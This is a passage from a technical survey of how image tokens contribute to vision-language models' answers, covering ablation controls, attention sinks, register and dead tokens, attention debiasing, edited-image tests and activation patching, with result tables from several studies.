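| Qwen2-VL-2B | Deletion | 1.21 vs. 0.94 | 1.89 vs. 1.59 | 2.40 vs. 2.18 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Insertion | 2.21 vs. 2.00 | 2.70 vs. 2.58 | 2.83 vs. 2.79 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | Deletion | 1.04 vs. 0.76 | 1.68 vs. 1.28 | 2.20 vs. 1.79 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | Insertion | 2.97 vs. 2.58 | 3.62 vs. 3.42 | 3.90 vs. 3.79 |
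| InternVL2.5-8B | Deletion | 1.24 vs. 1.07 | 1.82 vs. 1.63 | 2.27 vs. 2.02 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Insertion | 3.02 vs. 2.79 | 3.49 vs. 3.40 | 3.71 vs. 3.66 |
| InternVL3-2B | Deletion | 1.26 vs. 0.97 | 2.19 vs. 1.86 | 2.94 vs. 2.57 |
| InternVL3-2B | Insertion | 4.44 vs. 3.83 | 5.36 vs. 5.02 | 5.66 vs. 5.49 |

ERCR performs best in every comparison. Its lead on insertion shrinks by 70% or more between the 10% and 30% points in all four models, so averaging the score over the whole curve would hide much of the difference between the methods.

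The argument for small budgets applies to deletion but not to insertion. Deleting 10% of an image leaves 90% of it intact, but inserting 10% means replacing the other 90%, which is about as far from a normal photo as these tests go. The approximation is also doubtful for deletion. A drop of 1.21 in log-probability cuts a word's probability to 30% of its original value, which is not a small response, and ResNet-50 misclassified photos after only a small part was removed. Small deletions also miss evidence that is duplicated elsewhere in the image. They are still a sensible precaution, and the success of partial removal in the F-Fidelity experiments supports them.

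### What a random control can't correct

Subtracting the damage from removing random tokens isolates the effect of the chosen tokens only if both removals are otherwise equally disruptive. The ERCR results at 10, 20 and 30% include no random ranking, so they lack even this correction.

Removing a contiguous block of pixels can lower accuracy far more than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo removed random pixels from bird photos, either scattered across the image or in a single rectangle, without using any information about the model, and retrained a classifier each time. With 50% of the pixels gone, accuracy was 71.0% for scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. With 90% gone, it was 62.0% and 5.3%. Since the classifier had trained on such images, unfamiliarity can't explain the gap. A solid block removes more information because it leaves no neighbors to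 fill in for the missing pixels. An attribution method that selects compact regions would therefore lower accuracy more than a scattered control, even if it placed those regions at random.

Without retraining, a control that removes scattered tokens can also do too much damage, which makes a good ranking look worse than it is. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), scattered holes can add a misleading pattern and change predictions more than orderly removal does. Removing random blocks with the same size and shape as the selected region would deal with both this bias and the opposite one.

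Tokens with unusually large vectors are harder to match with random controls, which rarely include them. If 3 of 576 tokens are unusually large, 40 random tokens will miss all three about four times in five. Overwriting a large token with an average vector changes the input far more than overwriting an ordinary one. If the large token is also an attention sink, deleting it rescales all the other weights, as in the example with token a. Researchers could instead replace the large tokens with those from another photo, which would roughly preserve the size of the vectors while changing whatever they encode about the picture.

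## Do a token's position, attention and layer show what information it carries?

An image token's position in the picture and the attention it receives at each layer are easy to observe, but neither reliably shows what the token contributes. The vision encoder spreads content between patches, and some tokens receive attention while adding almost nothing. Partway through the language model, the text positions also come to hold much of the image's content.

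### How the encoder mixes patches

In each layer of a vision encoder, every patch position attends to the others and adds what it receives to its own vector. Neo and colleagues point out that this attention runs in both directions, so a patch in the top row can draw on patches in the bottom row, and vice versa.

In this invented example, a spoon covers patch a, while patches b and c show only the table. In one layer, b takes in 0.2 of a's content, and in a later layer, c takes in 0.5 of b's. The numbers measure how much of the spoon's content is at each position.

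| Stage | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before encoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first exchange | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| After the second exchange | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After someone overwrites a's token | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Overwriting a's token after encoding leaves 0.3 of the original information about the spoon at positions where the photo shows no spoon, whereas blacking out the spoon's pixels before encoding would have left none at any position. Only an experiment can show whether the language model can use the information that remains.

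Most of the information about an object seems to stay in the tokens on and near it. In LLaVA-1.5, overwriting an object's tokens and one ring around them broke most descriptions. Neo and colleagues also looked for object names inside the tokens with the logit lens, which takes a token's vector at an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally scores the next word. In 170 photos of large objects, an average of 23.7% of the tokens on the object gave its name at the best layer, typically around layer 26. The team picked the best layer separately for each photo, which somewhat inflates the figure. But the test also misses tokens that describe an object without naming it. For example, tokens on one sweater gave "cross" and the start of "diamond", which matched its pattern. In the newer Qwen2-VL-2B, only 6.5% of the tokens on the object gave its name.

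Finding a word at a token's position doesn't show that the token brought that content from the encoder. In a photo of apples, number words appeared at the positions of some background tokens, possibly as a count of the apples. Overwriting those tokens at the input didn't change the description, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions, so the language model had evidently written them there.

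### Register tokens and attention sinks

Register tokens and attention sinks are different tokens in LLaVA-1.5, although papers sometimes treat them as the same thing. Register tokens form in the vision encoder, while attention sinks form in the language model. Register tokens are mostly background patches with unusually long vectors, and they are the large-norm tokens in the ablation experiments.

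Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, identify sinks by a few coordinates that take on enormous values. For a vector x, they compute

φ(x) = largest |x_d| among the sink coordinates / √(average of all squared coordinates)

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sink coordinates are 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096. The start-of-sequence token, a well-known sink in text-only models, has its extreme values at the same coordinates. A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20, which means one coordinate accounts for at least 20²/4,096, or about 10%, of the vector's squared length. If the squared length were spread evenly, each coordinate would account for about 0.02%.

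The extreme values appear around layer 2 and persist to the end of the model. Kang and colleagues found that 90.5% of the sinks in one photo dataset lay in the background, but so did 82.9% of all image tokens. Position alone therefore barely helps to identify a sink.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of token in LLaVA-1.5-7B. It counted a token as a register if its vector had a norm above 75 in the encoder's last layer.

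| | Register tokens | Attention sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Where they form | vision encoder | language model |
| How to recognize them | long vector | extreme values in a few fixed coordinates |
| Attention in the language model | little | a lot |
| Average score after removal (52.7 before) | 52.8 | 52.7 |

The team doubts the common view that registers store information about the whole picture. Across 1,000 images, the average register vectors of different images had a cosine similarity above 0.99, and a vector that is the same for every image can't describe any of them. The similarity alone doesn't rule out image-specific information, because two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 can still differ by a perpendicular part about 14% as long as the vector. The removal result is better evidence, because scores across 12 benchmarks did not fall without the registers.

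### High attention, small contribution

To test whether sinks matter, Kang and colleagues stopped the text positions in LLaVA-1.5-7B from attending to the sinks and measured performance on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photo. Masking the sinks this way had little effect, while masking an equal number of random image tokens lowered performance significantly. Fan and colleagues removed the sinks from the input altogether, and the POPE score was 85.9 both before and after.

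The random control is less convincing. It drew new tokens at every layer, whereas sinks tend to persist from layer to layer, so the two interventions were not quite equivalent. It is also surprising that the control did harm, because Neo and colleagues overwrote 250 random tokens in the same model without changing any of the yes-or-no answers they tested. The evidence that the model can do without sinks on POPE is therefore stronger than the evidence that it needs random tokens.

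A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a token can get a lot of attention and hardly matter. Each token contributes its attention weight times its value vector:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Spoon | 0.02 | 3 | 0.06 |

The sink token gets 20 times as much attention as the spoon token, but the spoon token contributes three times as much as the sink. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, found this pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the most-attended sinks had much smaller value vectors than other image tokens. Kang and colleagues measured the length of the whole product of attention weight and value vector, and found that it was also much smaller for sinks.

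A long contribution may not move the decision margin at all, because it may point in a direction unrelated to the choice between "Yes" and "No".

Sinks may still have a use. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so its attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. In one example from *VisiPruner*, the image sinks held 5.3% of the attention. After *VisiPruner* removed them, sinks in the system prompt gained 5.1 percentage points.

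Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention on sinks to image tokens that weren't sinks, but only in heads that already focused on the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on GQA rose from 62.0 to 63.5, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 64.5 to 64.7. When they did the same in every head of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model could no longer produce responses and scored zero. The experiment also moved attention away from text sinks, so it doesn't prove that image sinks are essential. But it does show that attention on a sink can be useful to the model even if the token itself carries no information about the image.

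### Dead tokens

Fan, Tong and colleagues describe another group of uninformative tokens, which they call dead. Like sinks, dead tokens are almost identical from one image to the next, but they receive little attention. In LLaVA-1.5, about 30% of image tokens are dead, roughly 10% are registers or sinks, and the remaining 60% are "alive", meaning they carry content specific to the image.

Removing the dead tokens raised the model's average score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, lowered it to 50.1. Nearly all the improvement came from tasks in which the model has to locate an object, where the score rose from 54.0 to 57.7. Scores on the other tasks changed by at most 0.2 points, so the safest conclusion is that the model does not need the dead tokens.

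Tokens that carry no content about the image ("dead" tokens) make random controls easier to beat. If 40% of the tokens are dead, 100 random tokens include only about 60 that carry image content. A ranking can then beat a random selection in a removal test just by avoiding dead tokens, even if it doesn't order the rest correctly. A control drawn only from the other tokens would be stricter.

Even alive tokens rarely correspond neatly to one object. Fan and colleagues compared each token with the vectors for words in the model's vocabulary. Only about 2% of the tokens inside an object's bounding box matched the object's name when they entered the language model, and around 10% did after the seventh layer.

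The division into alive and dead tokens may exist only in older models. The researchers did not find the same repetitive clusters in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, whose tokens were more varied. Attention sinks are more widespread. Kang and colleagues also found the coordinates that identify them in Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B.

### Following content from image to text

To answer a question, the model has to move content from the image tokens to the position where it predicts the answer. Attention blocking tests when this happens. Researchers set the score for a chosen pair of positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight between them zero. If one of the pair is an image token, other positions can still use it.

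Neo and colleagues applied this to LLaVA-1.5 with open questions such as "What is on the bed?". They blocked links from either the object's tokens and their neighbors or all the other image tokens to the final position of the prompt. In the table, 1 means blocking had no effect and 0 means every answer became wrong.

| Layers blocked | Object and adjacent tokens | All other image tokens |
|---|---|---|
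| 1–10 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5–14 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 11–20 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 15–24 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 21–31 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The object's tokens matter most to the final position between layers 15 and 24. But with the direct links blocked in every layer, the model still got about two thirds of the answers right. Overwriting the same kind of selection of tokens at the input had broken 86.7% of the answers to open questions. The difference suggests that much of the content reaches the final position indirectly, through other image or question tokens.

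An earlier study suggested that the model might collect a summary of the picture in the bottom row of image tokens. But blocking the links from the rest of the image to that row had no effect at any depth.

Yin, Si and Wang, in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (CVPR 2025), place the main transfer much earlier. They scored each attention link in LLaVA-1.5-7B by multiplying its weight by the gradient of the loss. Links from the image to the instruction were strongest in layers 1 to 3, and links between image tokens dominated in layers 8 to 16. Blocking the image-to-instruction links changed predictions most in the first five layers and much less in the last five. They conclude that most visual information enters the instruction tokens in the early layers.

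The two studies blocked different links, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Content could reach the question tokens early and the final position later. But the *VisiPruner* experiments suggest another explanation for the early damage, that blocking all the image tokens also removes a place for surplus attention.

To separate the two effects, VisiPruner moved all the attention that text positions gave to the image onto a single image token. This keeps the total weight on the image unchanged but makes the other 575 tokens unavailable to the text. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on GQA, which is 61.95 without intervention.

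| Layers | All image-to-text links blocked | All image attention moved to one token |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 1–7 | 57.18 | 61.51 |
| 9–15 | 51.73 | 49.42 |

In the first seven layers, one token worked almost as well as 576, and the choice of token made little difference, so detailed image content can hardly have been reaching the text at that stage. In layers 9 to 15, moving the attention did not help at all, which suggests the model was now missing the content itself.

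This is strong evidence against the early-transfer account, at least for GQA. Yin and colleagues ran a control that blocked links from the image to random tokens, but it left the instruction's own attention intact, so it can't rule out the loss of a sink. The loss of a sink may also explain some of the 12% drop that Neo and colleagues found when they blocked most of the image in layers 1 to 10. The early layers may still do some visual processing, since the MME score fell from 1,507.6 to 1,411.2 in what appears to be the same one-token condition for layers 1 to 7.

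Attention also becomes a more useful score between the early and middle layers. Masking the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in layers 1 and 2 left the GQA score at 62.0 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and lowered it only from 63.6 to 63.2 in the newer InternVL2.5-8B. In layers 9 to 15 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, masking the 10% with the most attention lowered the score from 61.95 to 54.09, while masking the 10% with the least left it at 61.93. Middle-layer attention therefore picks out tokens that the model uses, along with some sinks.

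### When removal comes too late

Removing image tokens has little effect once the text positions hold the image information needed for the answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, discarding every image token from layer 20 onward lowered the GQA score from 61.95 to 59.13. Discarding them from layer 26 onward lowered it only to 61.91.

A pruning test at layer 26 would therefore make any ranking look good, including a random or reversed one, even if the model needed the pruned tokens at the input.

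Testing one layer at a time has the opposite weakness, because it can understate how much the model needs the image. When VisiPruner skipped visual processing in layer 20 alone, the score fell only to 61.66. Discarding the image from that point on caused a larger loss, so the model still needed it, but later layers could make up for the skipped one, much as duplicate tokens can make up for each other.

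The effect of removing image tokens also depends on the type of answer. A model processes the whole prompt and stores the results before it writes anything. The team removed the image from these stored results in every layer, so the model could not use it again while writing. The GQA score barely changed, from 62.0 to 61.7, but the score on MM-Vet, which asks for longer answers, fell from 31.2 to 26.1. GQA answers are only a word or phrase, and the model chooses the first token before the removal takes effect. A longer answer may require the model to return to the image several times, so results from short answers can make image tokens seem dispensable when they are still needed.

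### Correcting attention scores

If attention mixes useful information with known biases, researchers can try to remove the biases. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) corrects for two. One is the preference for tokens late in the sequence, which pushed FastV's selections toward the bottom of the image. The other is attention to padding, the blank area that some software adds to make a photo square.

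They fit a curve to the average attention at each position over many images, and divide each token's attention by it:

f(x) = μe^(σx), corrected score of token i = a_i / f(i/L)

Here a_i is the original attention, L is the number of image tokens, and σ measures how steeply attention rises toward the end of the sequence. Padding tokens get a score of zero.

Suppose μ is 0.001 and σ is 1.4, so the curve rises from 0.001 at the top of the image to about 0.004 at the bottom. An object token at the top has attention of 0.002, and a blank token at the bottom has 0.004. Dividing each by the curve's value at its position gives corrected scores of 2 and about 1, so the object token now ranks higher.

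The team applied this to six pruning methods that rank tokens at least partly by attention. One of them is HiMAP, which Yin and colleagues built on their account of information flow. These are the averages over ten benchmarks for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 128 tokens, compared with 63.1 for the unpruned model:

| Method | Original attention | Corrected attention |
|---|---|---|
| FastV | 59.6 | 62.5 |
| HiMAP | 59.0 | 61.4 |
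| iLLaVA | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| PyramidDrop | 60.5 | 61.6 |
| SparseVLM | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| TokenCarve | 61.5 | 61.9 |

With the correction, FastV recovered 2.9 of the 3.5 points it had lost. Its POPE score rose from 72.0 to 83.1, close to the full model's 85.9. The position curve is the same for every picture, so this part of the correction adds no information about the particular image. A large share of FastV's errors must have come from the tokens' positions in the sequence or from padding, and a heat map of its original scores would have shown those biases as if they were evidence.

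The gains don't show that the corrected scores are faithful. Removing a bias toward the bottom also spreads the selected tokens more evenly over the image, which helps by itself, and the comparison has no baseline that selects random or evenly spaced tokens. The correction could also remove real information. If photographers tend to put important things in the lower half of a picture, part of the average rise in attention reflects content, and dividing by the curve removes that part too.

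Position and padding are also not the only problems. A sink in the middle of an ordinary photo keeps its high score after this correction. *VisiPruner* deals with sinks by taking the value vectors into account. It sets one token's attention weight to zero, leaves the other weights alone, and measures how much the attention output changes. In a single head, the change is exactly

original output − new output = A(i, j) × v_j

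which is the product in the sink calculation above. The table compares this ranking with three based on attention alone. Each keeps about ten image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Ranking | GQA | TextVQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the last text token | 60.3 | 57.1 | 25.4 |
| Attention from the instruction | 58.0 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| Attention from image tokens | 55.2 | 52.0 | 20.9 |
| Change in attention output | 61.3 | 57.8 | 31.9 |

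Including the value vectors helped a little on the short-answer benchmarks and a lot on MM-Vet. Some of the gain may come from the choice of layer, because the attention rankings all used layer 16, while *VisiPruner* chooses a suitable layer for each input. On GQA, the choice of which positions' attention to count mattered more than the value vectors did, so a token's attention score depends on that choice even within one layer.

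None of these corrections address the tendency of attention in the vision encoder to give similar tokens similar scores. *When Attention Collapses* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attention varies among tokens with similar features, relative to its variation over the whole image. In the deeper layers of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, similar tokens received increasingly similar attention. If one patch of a patterned wall scores highly, its neighbors probably do too, so the top-scoring tokens include many near-copies.

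### Stating the layer and the intervention

A claim that a token is important needs to say at which layer and after what kind of intervention. Each of these interventions leaves the model with different information:

| Intervention | What the model can still use |
|---|---|
| Hide the pixels before encoding | the rest of the picture |
| Overwrite the token after encoding | also whatever the encoder spread to other tokens |
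| Remove the token at layer K | also whatever other positions absorbed before layer K |
| Block its link to the final position | also whatever reaches that position through other tokens |
| Remove it once the answer has begun | also everything the text absorbed from the prompt |

The claim that the spoon's tokens matter is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies the intervention, the layer and the measured effect. For example, others can check whether overwriting the spoon's 12 tokens at the language model's input lowers the margin for "Yes" by 1.5. That result could hold even if the same tokens had no effect at layer 26.

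Researchers should also state which layer supplies the score, since it can differ from the layer where they run the test. For example, Takezoe and colleagues used middle-layer attention to choose which tokens to discard at layer 2. Discarding the same tokens at a middle layer would have been an easier test.

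## What do edited images reveal that removing tokens does not?

Suppose a model says that a car is red, but stops saying so after someone overwrites the car's tokens. The model may have lost the evidence, or it may be reacting to an unfamiliar input. If someone instead repaints the car blue in the photo and the answer becomes "blue", a reaction to unfamiliar input is a much less plausible explanation, because it would rarely produce the correct new answer. If the model still answers "red", its answer doesn't depend on the paint as it should.

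An edit that changes the correct answer tests more than a blank does, because a blank doesn't establish a new correct answer. When a gray rectangle covers a red car, a model might answer "gray", "white" or still "red", and none of these is clearly wrong.

### Making the edits

Researchers usually remove an object by finding its outline with segmentation software and having an image generator fill the hole with plausible background, which is called inpainting. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used inpainting to filter the photos for their ablations. A swap puts a different object in the same place. An attribute change keeps the object but alters one property, such as its color.

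Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built the Visual CounterFact dataset by changing the color or size of objects in images. They collected photos of objects with a well-known color, such as strawberries, on white backgrounds. For each object, they chose a new color that was unlikely according to LLaVA-NeXT, then shifted the hue inside the object's outline while preserving its texture and shading. For a second task, they resized pairs of objects so that, for example, a fly was bigger than a strawberry. The dataset has 575 color edits and 877 size edits, each with an unedited counterpart.

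The team asked two questions about each color image: "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" Recoloring the strawberry changes the correct answer to the first question but not to the second. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | "This", original | "This", recolored | "Most", original | "Most", recolored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
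| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

All three models identify the new color nearly as well as the old one, so their answers to the first question depend on the object's pixels. Their answers to the second question also depend on those pixels, although they shouldn't. An edit can therefore be informative even when it doesn't change the correct answer.

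The researchers also switched the models from the usual answer to the visible one by adding a fixed vector at the last text position. This worked in 92.5% of color cases and 74.6% of size cases on average. It shows that the choice between the two answers can still be changed at that position in the middle and later layers, but it doesn't show which image tokens supplied the color.

### Seeing without Looking

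Edits to ordinary photos gave less reassuring results. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, mainly on 300 questions from POPE, the benchmark that asks whether an object is in a photo. It first deleted random image tokens just before the language model. With 75% of the tokens gone, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3 points of accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B scored slightly higher with a quarter of their tokens deleted than with none deleted, though a small gain on 300 questions is probably noise.

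The models' accuracy still depends on the image. When the team replaced each photo with a black picture, accuracy fell to 50% or 51% in six models and to 57% in Gemma. The paper calls this condition "no image", although the models receive the black picture.

An accuracy of 50% probably reflects models answering "no" to black pictures rather than guessing. In a version of the test that also offered "unknown", five of the seven models never said "yes" to a black picture, and a sixth almost never did. "No" is the correct answer for a black picture, and the test marked it wrong half the time only because it still used the answers for the original photos.

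Blacking out three quarters of the photo lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 94% to 76%, while deleting three quarters of the tokens at random lowered it by only about 3 points. The random deletion left tokens from all over the picture. Because it lowered accuracy so little, POPE accuracy is weak evidence for any method that keeps a quarter of the tokens.

The team then took only the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and edited the object that each question asked about. They blacked out the object's exact shape, blacked out its whole bounding box, or used Google's Gemini image editor to replace it with an unrelated object. 117 of the photos with a swapped object passed the team's checks. The table shows how often the models answered that the original object was present.

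| Model | Original | Object black | Box black | Object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 94% | 67% | 46% | not tested |

The correct answer after a swap is always "no", but the models answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. With 117 photos, each figure is uncertain by up to about 9 points. The order of the models in the middle is therefore not reliable, but LLaVA-1.5 clearly did worse than the Qwen models.

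Covering an object can understate how much a model's answer depends on it. For Qwen3-VL-8B, covering the object with a black box lowered the "yes" rate by only 15 points, while swapping it for a different object lowered the rate by 65 points. A baseball glove could still be behind a black box, but a teapot in the glove's place is evidence that the glove isn't there.

Counting changed answers also hides a good deal. The paper reports the decision margin between "yes" and "no" for the same kinds of edit, without naming the model:

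| Input | Average margin | Average probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 0.93 |
| Object black | 2.20 | 0.77 |
| Box black | 1.14 | 0.61 |
| Object swapped | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Black picture | −0.14 | 0.47 |

A margin of 4.56 corresponds to odds of about 96 to 1 in favor of "yes", and a margin of 2.20 to about 9 to 1. Blacking out the object lowered the margin in 86% of cases, and in 62% of them by more than 1, even though most answers stayed the same.

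Lan and colleagues also asked the model to list likely objects and checked how highly it ranked the target object's name as the first word of its reply. The median rank was 85th for the original photos and 458th after the swap. They conclude that the model represents the object only weakly even when it is visible. One word is too little evidence for that conclusion, since a list can begin with "The" or with a different object. But the drop in rank confirms that the swap removed evidence the model had been using.

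### Why did the models keep saying "yes"?

Lan and colleagues describe the models' reliance on vision as shallow and explain the answers mainly by scene context. They may be right, but language habits, redundancy and imperfect edits could produce the same answers.

A baseball field suggests a glove even when no glove is visible. The "yes" rate fell further when the researchers blacked out the whole box than when they blacked out only the object's exact shape. The box hides both some of the surroundings and the object's outline, which can itself show what was there, so either could explain the larger drop. A better test would remove the object by inpainting, which leaves no outline, and then replace the background.

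Language habits alone can't explain most of the results. A model with a general tendency to say "yes" would also say it when shown a black picture, but most of the models said "no". The exception was Gemma-3-12B, which said "yes" to 36% of the questions about black pictures. Habits could still matter in combination with the scene, for example if the word "glove" makes a model give more weight to the baseball field.

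Redundancy among tokens may explain why random deletion did so little damage, but not why the models output "yes" after a swap. The researchers edited each image before it reached the vision encoder, so no token could hold information from the original object's pixels. The only remaining source of redundancy would be a second copy of the object elsewhere in the photo. The researchers kept only photos with one clearly identifiable target, but their detection software could have missed a small or partly hidden copy.

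The edits may also be imperfect, because a replacement might resemble the original object or leave part of it in place. The researchers checked the photos by hand, but they give no error rate and did not run photos through the editor without changing the object.

In the paper's test that offered "unknown" as an answer, six of the models wrongly said "yes" to only 1% to 5% of POPE's questions about objects absent from unedited photos, and Gemma to 12%. So the models don't say "yes" to just any absent object. Either the scenes suggest the swapped object much more strongly than they suggest POPE's absent objects, or the edits left something behind. Real photos of similar scenes without the object would help to decide between the two.

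Context probably explains much of the difference. The objects in Visual CounterFact stand on white backgrounds, with no scene to support the old answer, and the models followed the edit almost every time. But the tasks also differ, since naming a visible color is easier than noticing that something is missing.

### Using edits to test a ranking

Lan and colleagues chose what to edit based on the question, so their results don't test any attribution method. To test one, researchers could edit a region that the method ranks high and another of the same size and shape that it ranks low, then compare how the answers change. Both edits should be of the same kind and made with the same software. A third version, which the software reproduces without any edit, would show how much the process alone changes the answers.

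Suppose researchers do this with 100 photos and questions about color (the numbers are invented):

| Edit | Answers that change |
|---|---|
| Recolor the top-ranked region | 62 |
| Recolor a low-ranked region of equal size | 9 |
| Reproduce the photo unchanged | 6 |

The ranking clearly separates regions that matter from regions that don't. The researchers should also count how many of the 62 answers changed to the new color, because a model that switches from "red" to "green" after the car turns blue has reacted to the edit but has not identified the new color.

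The low-ranked region should also contain an object. If it were bare wall, recoloring it would change few answers, so a method that merely finds objects would pass the test without identifying the object the model used.

An unchanged answer is evidence against a ranking only if the edit altered something relevant to the question. Recoloring a spoon shouldn't change the answer to "Is there a spoon in this image?", however important the spoon's tokens are. The answer may also stay the same because the photo contains the same evidence elsewhere, as in the earlier example of two tokens that show the same red car.

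Editing an image tests regions of the picture rather than tokens, because changing a region's pixels also changes tokens elsewhere. To find which tokens account for the difference between the original and edited runs, researchers need to copy tokens from one run into the other.

### Transplanting tokens between two runs

Token transplanting, a form of activation patching, starts with two runs of the model, one on the original photo and one on the edited photo. Researchers then repeat the edited run, but replace the vectors at chosen positions with the vectors from the same positions in the original run. If the answer moves back toward the original one, those vectors carry information that distinguishes the two photos and that the model uses. The usual measure is

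recovery = (patched − edited) / (original − edited)

where each term is the model's score for the original answer in that run. Recovery is 0 if the transplant changes nothing and 1 if it restores the original score.

Take the red car again, with the margin of "red" over "blue" as the score. In this invented example, the margin is 4 for the original photo and −2 for the photo with the blue car. The researchers transplant tokens just before the language model:

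| Tokens from the original run | Margin | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 |
| 12 top-ranked tokens | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 12 random tokens | −1.7 | 0.05 |
| All 576 image tokens | 4 | 1 |

The top-ranked tokens restore three quarters of the difference, 15 times as much as the random ones. The transplanted vectors come from a real photo, which avoids most of the problems with zeros and average vectors.

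However, random tokens are a weak control if the edit is confined to the car, because tokens far from the car are almost the same in both runs and transplanting them has almost no effect. Any ranking that puts the car near the top will beat random tokens, even if it orders the car's own tokens badly. A stricter control would transplant the 12 tokens whose vectors differ most between the two runs. An attribution method adds something only if its tokens recover more than those do. Another option is to draw the random tokens from inside the edited region.

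The ratio also becomes unstable when an edit barely changes the score, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) averages recovery only over pairs that the model judges correctly, so the two answers always differ.

Some evidence from text models suggests that attribution can pass this kind of test. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) transplanted groups of tokens that often received high attribution scores in Gemma-4-E4B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Transplanting these groups recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as transplanting equal numbers of random tokens. The groups included filler tokens such as line breaks, which few people would have picked as important.

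### What transplants have found

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) introduced NOTICE, an early method of this kind that uses a second photo instead of random noise as the altered input. The two photos differ in one labeled respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. They drew the pairs from three existing datasets covering actions, the states of objects, and facial expressions. They asked questions with two possible answers, ran the model on the second photo, and inserted internal states from its run on the first.

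The conclusions depended on how the input was altered. In BLIP, an older vision-language model, the middle layers appeared important in tests with semantic image pairs, but only the last layer did in tests with noise. Pairs made by inpainting gave results much like those from matched photos. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, transplanting a single attention head's output at the word for the correct answer changed the difference between the two answers' logits by at most 0.016 on average. At the "Assistant:" marker, just before the response, the change reached about 0.4.

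NOTICE makes its transplants only at text positions, so it does not test a ranking of image tokens. Its matched photos are also different pictures, with different backgrounds and camera angles, so moving image tokens between them would move those differences too.

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) transplanted image tokens using recolored objects from Visual CounterFact. They ran each model on a recolored object, such as a blue banana, and at a chosen layer inserted vectors from the run on the ordinary yellow one. The table shows how many of 100 answers switched from the visible color to the usual one.

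| Model | All positions | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

If the question is the same, replacing every vector at one layer with those from the yellow-banana run makes the rest of the computation identical to that run, so the answer has to match. The first column, which ranges from 60 to 84 across nine models, is therefore only an upper bound for the other two, although the team presents it as causal evidence.

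In most of the models, the image tokens alone produced nearly the whole effect. But in Qwen2-VL-7B, they alone produced 57 of 82 switches. The text tokens alone produced none, so about 25 switches needed both.

The team's conclusion that text tokens carry almost none of the effect holds only at the layers tested. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that the information moves between tokens from layer to layer. Their image pairs share a request and differ in one small region, such as a traffic light that is green in one photo and red in the other, and the model judges whether the request is safe. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the tokens of the edited region carried the verdict in the early layers, the text after the image carried it in the middle layers, and the last input token carried it in the late layers. Transplanting the right image tokens at a late layer would therefore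 recover little of the effect.

This study is unusually careful for work on image tokens. The researchers had an image generator make an unsafe version of each safe photo, then copied only the edited region back into the original, so the two match everywhere else. The edits cover a median of 2.65% of the image. For each pair, the researchers transplanted the edited region's tokens and three random sets of equal size from outside it. They also added noise to the image tokens, which changed the verdict to "safe" for only 28 of 66 unsafe photos.

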